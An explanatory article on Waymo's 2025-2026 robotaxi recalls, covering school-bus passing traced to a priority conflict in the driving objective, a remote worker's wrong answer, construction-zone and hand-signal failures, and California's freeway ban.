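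The test from the four-way stop shows that the objective was at fault as well as the predictions. A school bus with its arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so a car with perfect predictions would correctly predict that it wasn't holding the bus up. But Waymo's description also covers other priority vehicles, and a city bus waiting behind the stopped car really is held up. With perfect predictions, the car in the example would put the chance at 100% and drive on. The new predictions therefore exposed a flaw that was already in the objective.

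Waymo's filing does not state whether engineers wrote the yielding features by hand or trained them on data. The features could be a rule, a term in a cost function, or behaviour learned from recordings of drivers making room for buses. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so the filing's only explanation is in the description of the defect. The recall is therefore not evidence that the cars learned to pass school buses from human drivers, although many human drivers do so. The filing also does not mention the more assertive driving style that Waymo had been introducing.

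### What the remedy changed

The updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo doesn't explain how it made this change, and there is more than one way to do it.

In the example, an engineer could raise the penalty for passing the arm from 5 points to 12. The penalty for staying is at most 10 points, so the car would stay even if it were certain to be impeding the bus. But if the car estimated a 70% chance that it was impeding the bus and a 70% chance that it was also blocking a city bus, the expected penalty for staying would be 14 points, and it would drive on again. A rulebook that ranks the stop arm first avoids this.

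Going back to the old prediction method would also have stopped the violations the new one caused. But it would have left the priorities unchanged, and a later change to the predictions could have brought the behaviour back.

The dates show how long the fault lasted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the software release |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use |
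| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then goes on before the arm retracts |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company links to the fault |
| October 30 | An internal safety committee decides on an urgent update |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
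| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall documented the fault but required no further repairs. The company reported no collisions related to the behaviour and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. As with Tesla's rolling stops, this reduces the danger only for people the cars detect.

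Waymo called the recall voluntary, but the regulator had already asked about one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17 after media reports of an incident in Atlanta. On November 24, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later.

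Before deciding, the board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo doesn't give those rates in the filing or explain how they affected the decision. The rates would help to estimate the added danger, but they measure a descriptive norm (what drivers actually do), and a car that illegally passes buses less often than people do still breaks the law each time.

### Violations outside the recall

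The faulty release that Waymo recalled explains only some of the violations in Austin and Atlanta. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin school district has 20 videos of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses since the first week of classes in August 2025. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Education Week. Both counts begin before the release was in broad use and before the first event that Waymo traced to it.

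Waymo's own account also implies earlier violations, because its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. A spokesperson for the Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by December 1. Waymo links only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, so at least eight of Austin's either had another cause or had a connection to it that the company had not made.

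The Atlanta car that prompted the federal investigation drove around the bus, past the stop arm and a second safety arm close to where students were getting off. The Straits Times reports that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. That fits the pattern in the recall, but a car can stop and start again for other reasons.

The 20th Austin citation raised doubts about the remedy because, according to the district, it came after Waymo had finished the update. The district had asked Waymo on November 20 to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were enough to improve safety.

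According to School Transportation News, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven school buses for a four-hour test, but more violations followed. Such a test can record how the lights and stop arms look from many angles. It is less useful for finding conflicts that arise only in traffic, such as a city bus waiting behind the car.

Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reports that Atlanta schools told bus drivers to make sure a Waymo car had stopped completely before they opened the doors. This is a sensible precaution against a car that never stops, but it offers little protection if the car stops and then moves off again.

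### A remote worker's wrong answer

In one violation after the update, the car appears to have followed the right priority and then received the wrong information. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way on the undivided road, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

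The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver then passed the bus, this time travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended arms. The driver behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody crashed.

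The worker's answer was a human error. If the worker had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have kept waiting, so the incident doesn't show that its objective was wrong. The car also did not follow a bad descriptive norm, since four drivers had already passed the bus while it waited. A car designed to copy the surrounding traffic might have passed the bus without consulting the worker.

Waymo's engineers still had to decide how much weight to give a single answer. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and remote workers answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is 32% by Bayes' rule. A car that combined the answer with its own evidence would ask again or keep waiting, while one that treated the answer as final would go. The NTSB doesn't report how confident the software was, how it used the answer, or why the worker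 got it wrong.

A wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends a car past children who are boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" holds up traffic until somebody corrects it. Waymo could therefore require a second worker to confirm a "No" but not a "Yes". If each worker is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both would give a wrong "No" in 1 case in 400. Their errors may not be independent, though, because an unclear camera image could mislead them both.

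The NTSB is also examining other violations in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It had not determined a probable cause for any of them when it released its account in March.

### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that the agency closed its earlier investigation in favour of the query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update, though opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency will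 also try to find out what caused these later incidents.

The public can't see how many incidents NHTSA counted, so "most" is hard to interpret. The period after the update was also much longer than the period before it. If Waymo's cars had passed 20 buses in the 13 weeks before the update was complete and 22 in the 30 school weeks afterwards, most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about half. That would be an improvement, but if the update had removed the only cause, one would expect the incidents to stop.

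Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is meaningful evidence of improvement, because Austin alone counted 20 violations in about 15 weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, Austin would have had more than 20 further violations between the end of March and early November, even excluding the summer holidays.

However, a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. The first event in the 2025 recall, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never led to a citation. Waymo could give a clearer answer by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed.

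The reply is also consistent with NHTSA's count. If most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026, the first remedy may have been inadequate and later changes may have fixed the problem. The query should help establish this, because NHTSA is seeking both the number of later incidents and their causes. Some of these incidents could have the same cause as the January 12 case, which no change to the car's priorities would have prevented.

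### Construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo issued several other recalls in 2026 for cars failing to stop when they should have or entering places they should have stayed out of. The faults behind them differ.

| Recall | What the cars did | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 26E026, flooded lanes | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Wrong response to a hazard they had detected |
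| 26E035, events in Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs | Recognition |
| 26E035, events near San Francisco | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Priorities, recognition or both |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Cause not published |
| 26E087, hand signals | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | Memory |

The flood recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and still not respond safely, though it has little to do with social norms. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow without stopping on faster roads after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to drive through. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that, as an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and placed more weather limits on where the cars could operate.

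The construction-zone recall is the closest parallel to the school bus case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 events in which cars drove into construction zones. It says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

In six of the events, in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo leaves open whether these cars failed to recognise the zone or recognised it but prioritised something else.

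A conflict of priorities could arise easily there. If a car sees debris ahead and an empty lane beside it, moving over is usually the safe choice. Cones don't physically block the lane, and workers may not be in view yet. A cost function that counts only the visible risk of a collision could therefore rate the closed lane as the safest place on the freeway. As with the stop arm, the car would need to treat the closure as a reason to stay out even when it can't see anybody at risk. (Waymo doesn't identify the hazards its cars were avoiding.)

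The remedy addressed both possible faults. Waymo made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked these zones above other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The last change helps even when the software isn't certain. Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19, and it appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo attributes the incidents only to unusual circumstances in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*,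 so it is unclear whether the June remedy got the priorities wrong or the cars still failed to recognise the closures.

Waymo filed recall 26E087, on hand signals, the same day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news post that relays the filing, gives the most detailed account. On May 8, 2026, officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times also reports that something temporarily blocked the view of the officer.

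This looks like a failure of memory. The car recognised the signal and obeyed it, so its recognition and priorities were working at that point. But if its software's state contains only what the sensors detect at that moment, the instruction is lost when a truck hides the person who gave it. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the policy no longer has the information it needs. The software has to store the instruction until an officer gives a new one.

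Engineers then have to decide when the instruction expires. If the officer leaves while out of the sensors' view, a car that keeps following the instruction for too long will stay at the intersection with nobody to release it. Waymo completed its update on November 6 but hasn't explained how the update handles this.

A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, although it omits the exact day. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph in Austin when it collided with a car that an officer had directed into the intersection. Tow trucks removed both cars, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and then went "after cross traffic cleared", but did not mention that an officer had told it to stop. Someone reading only this report could easily take the crash for an ordinary misjudgment about right of way.

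The hand-signal crash also resembles the school bus violations from outside, because the car stopped correctly and then set off too soon. In the 2025 recall, the signal was still there, but another aim outweighed it. On January 12, a person told the car that the signal was not active, and in the hand-signal crash, the car lost track of the signal. A stricter ranking of priorities would help only with the failure in the 2025 recall.

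### The freeway suspension

Another incident, on November 6, involved a norm that drivers mostly learn on the road. California's highway police sometimes run a traffic break, weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on to slow traffic, so that workers have room or debris can be cleared. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass the patrol car and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

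Waymo hasn't published the reason. The software may not have recognised the manoeuvre, or it may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. A car that copied the drivers around it, like Landolfi and Dragan's, would have held back if those drivers did.

The day before, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area elsewhere in the Bay Area. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States. It had offered them in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles County, Miami, Phoenix and Austin, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends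 all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

Waymo paused freeway driving nationally but refused to stop operating near Austin's schools during bus hours. A freeway pause is easier to carry out because the cars can take other roads, whereas a pause around school buses would take them off many city streets at busy times. The freeway pause is still expensive. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports. In both cases, keeping the cars away would have protected people while Waymo looked for the cause, without requiring the software to recognise anything new.

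The freeway suspension was still in force on November 30, when Rivers reported that Waymo did not yet have a remedy for the closed-lane recall. The company still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways without them, it must show the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has corrected the faults that led to the ban.
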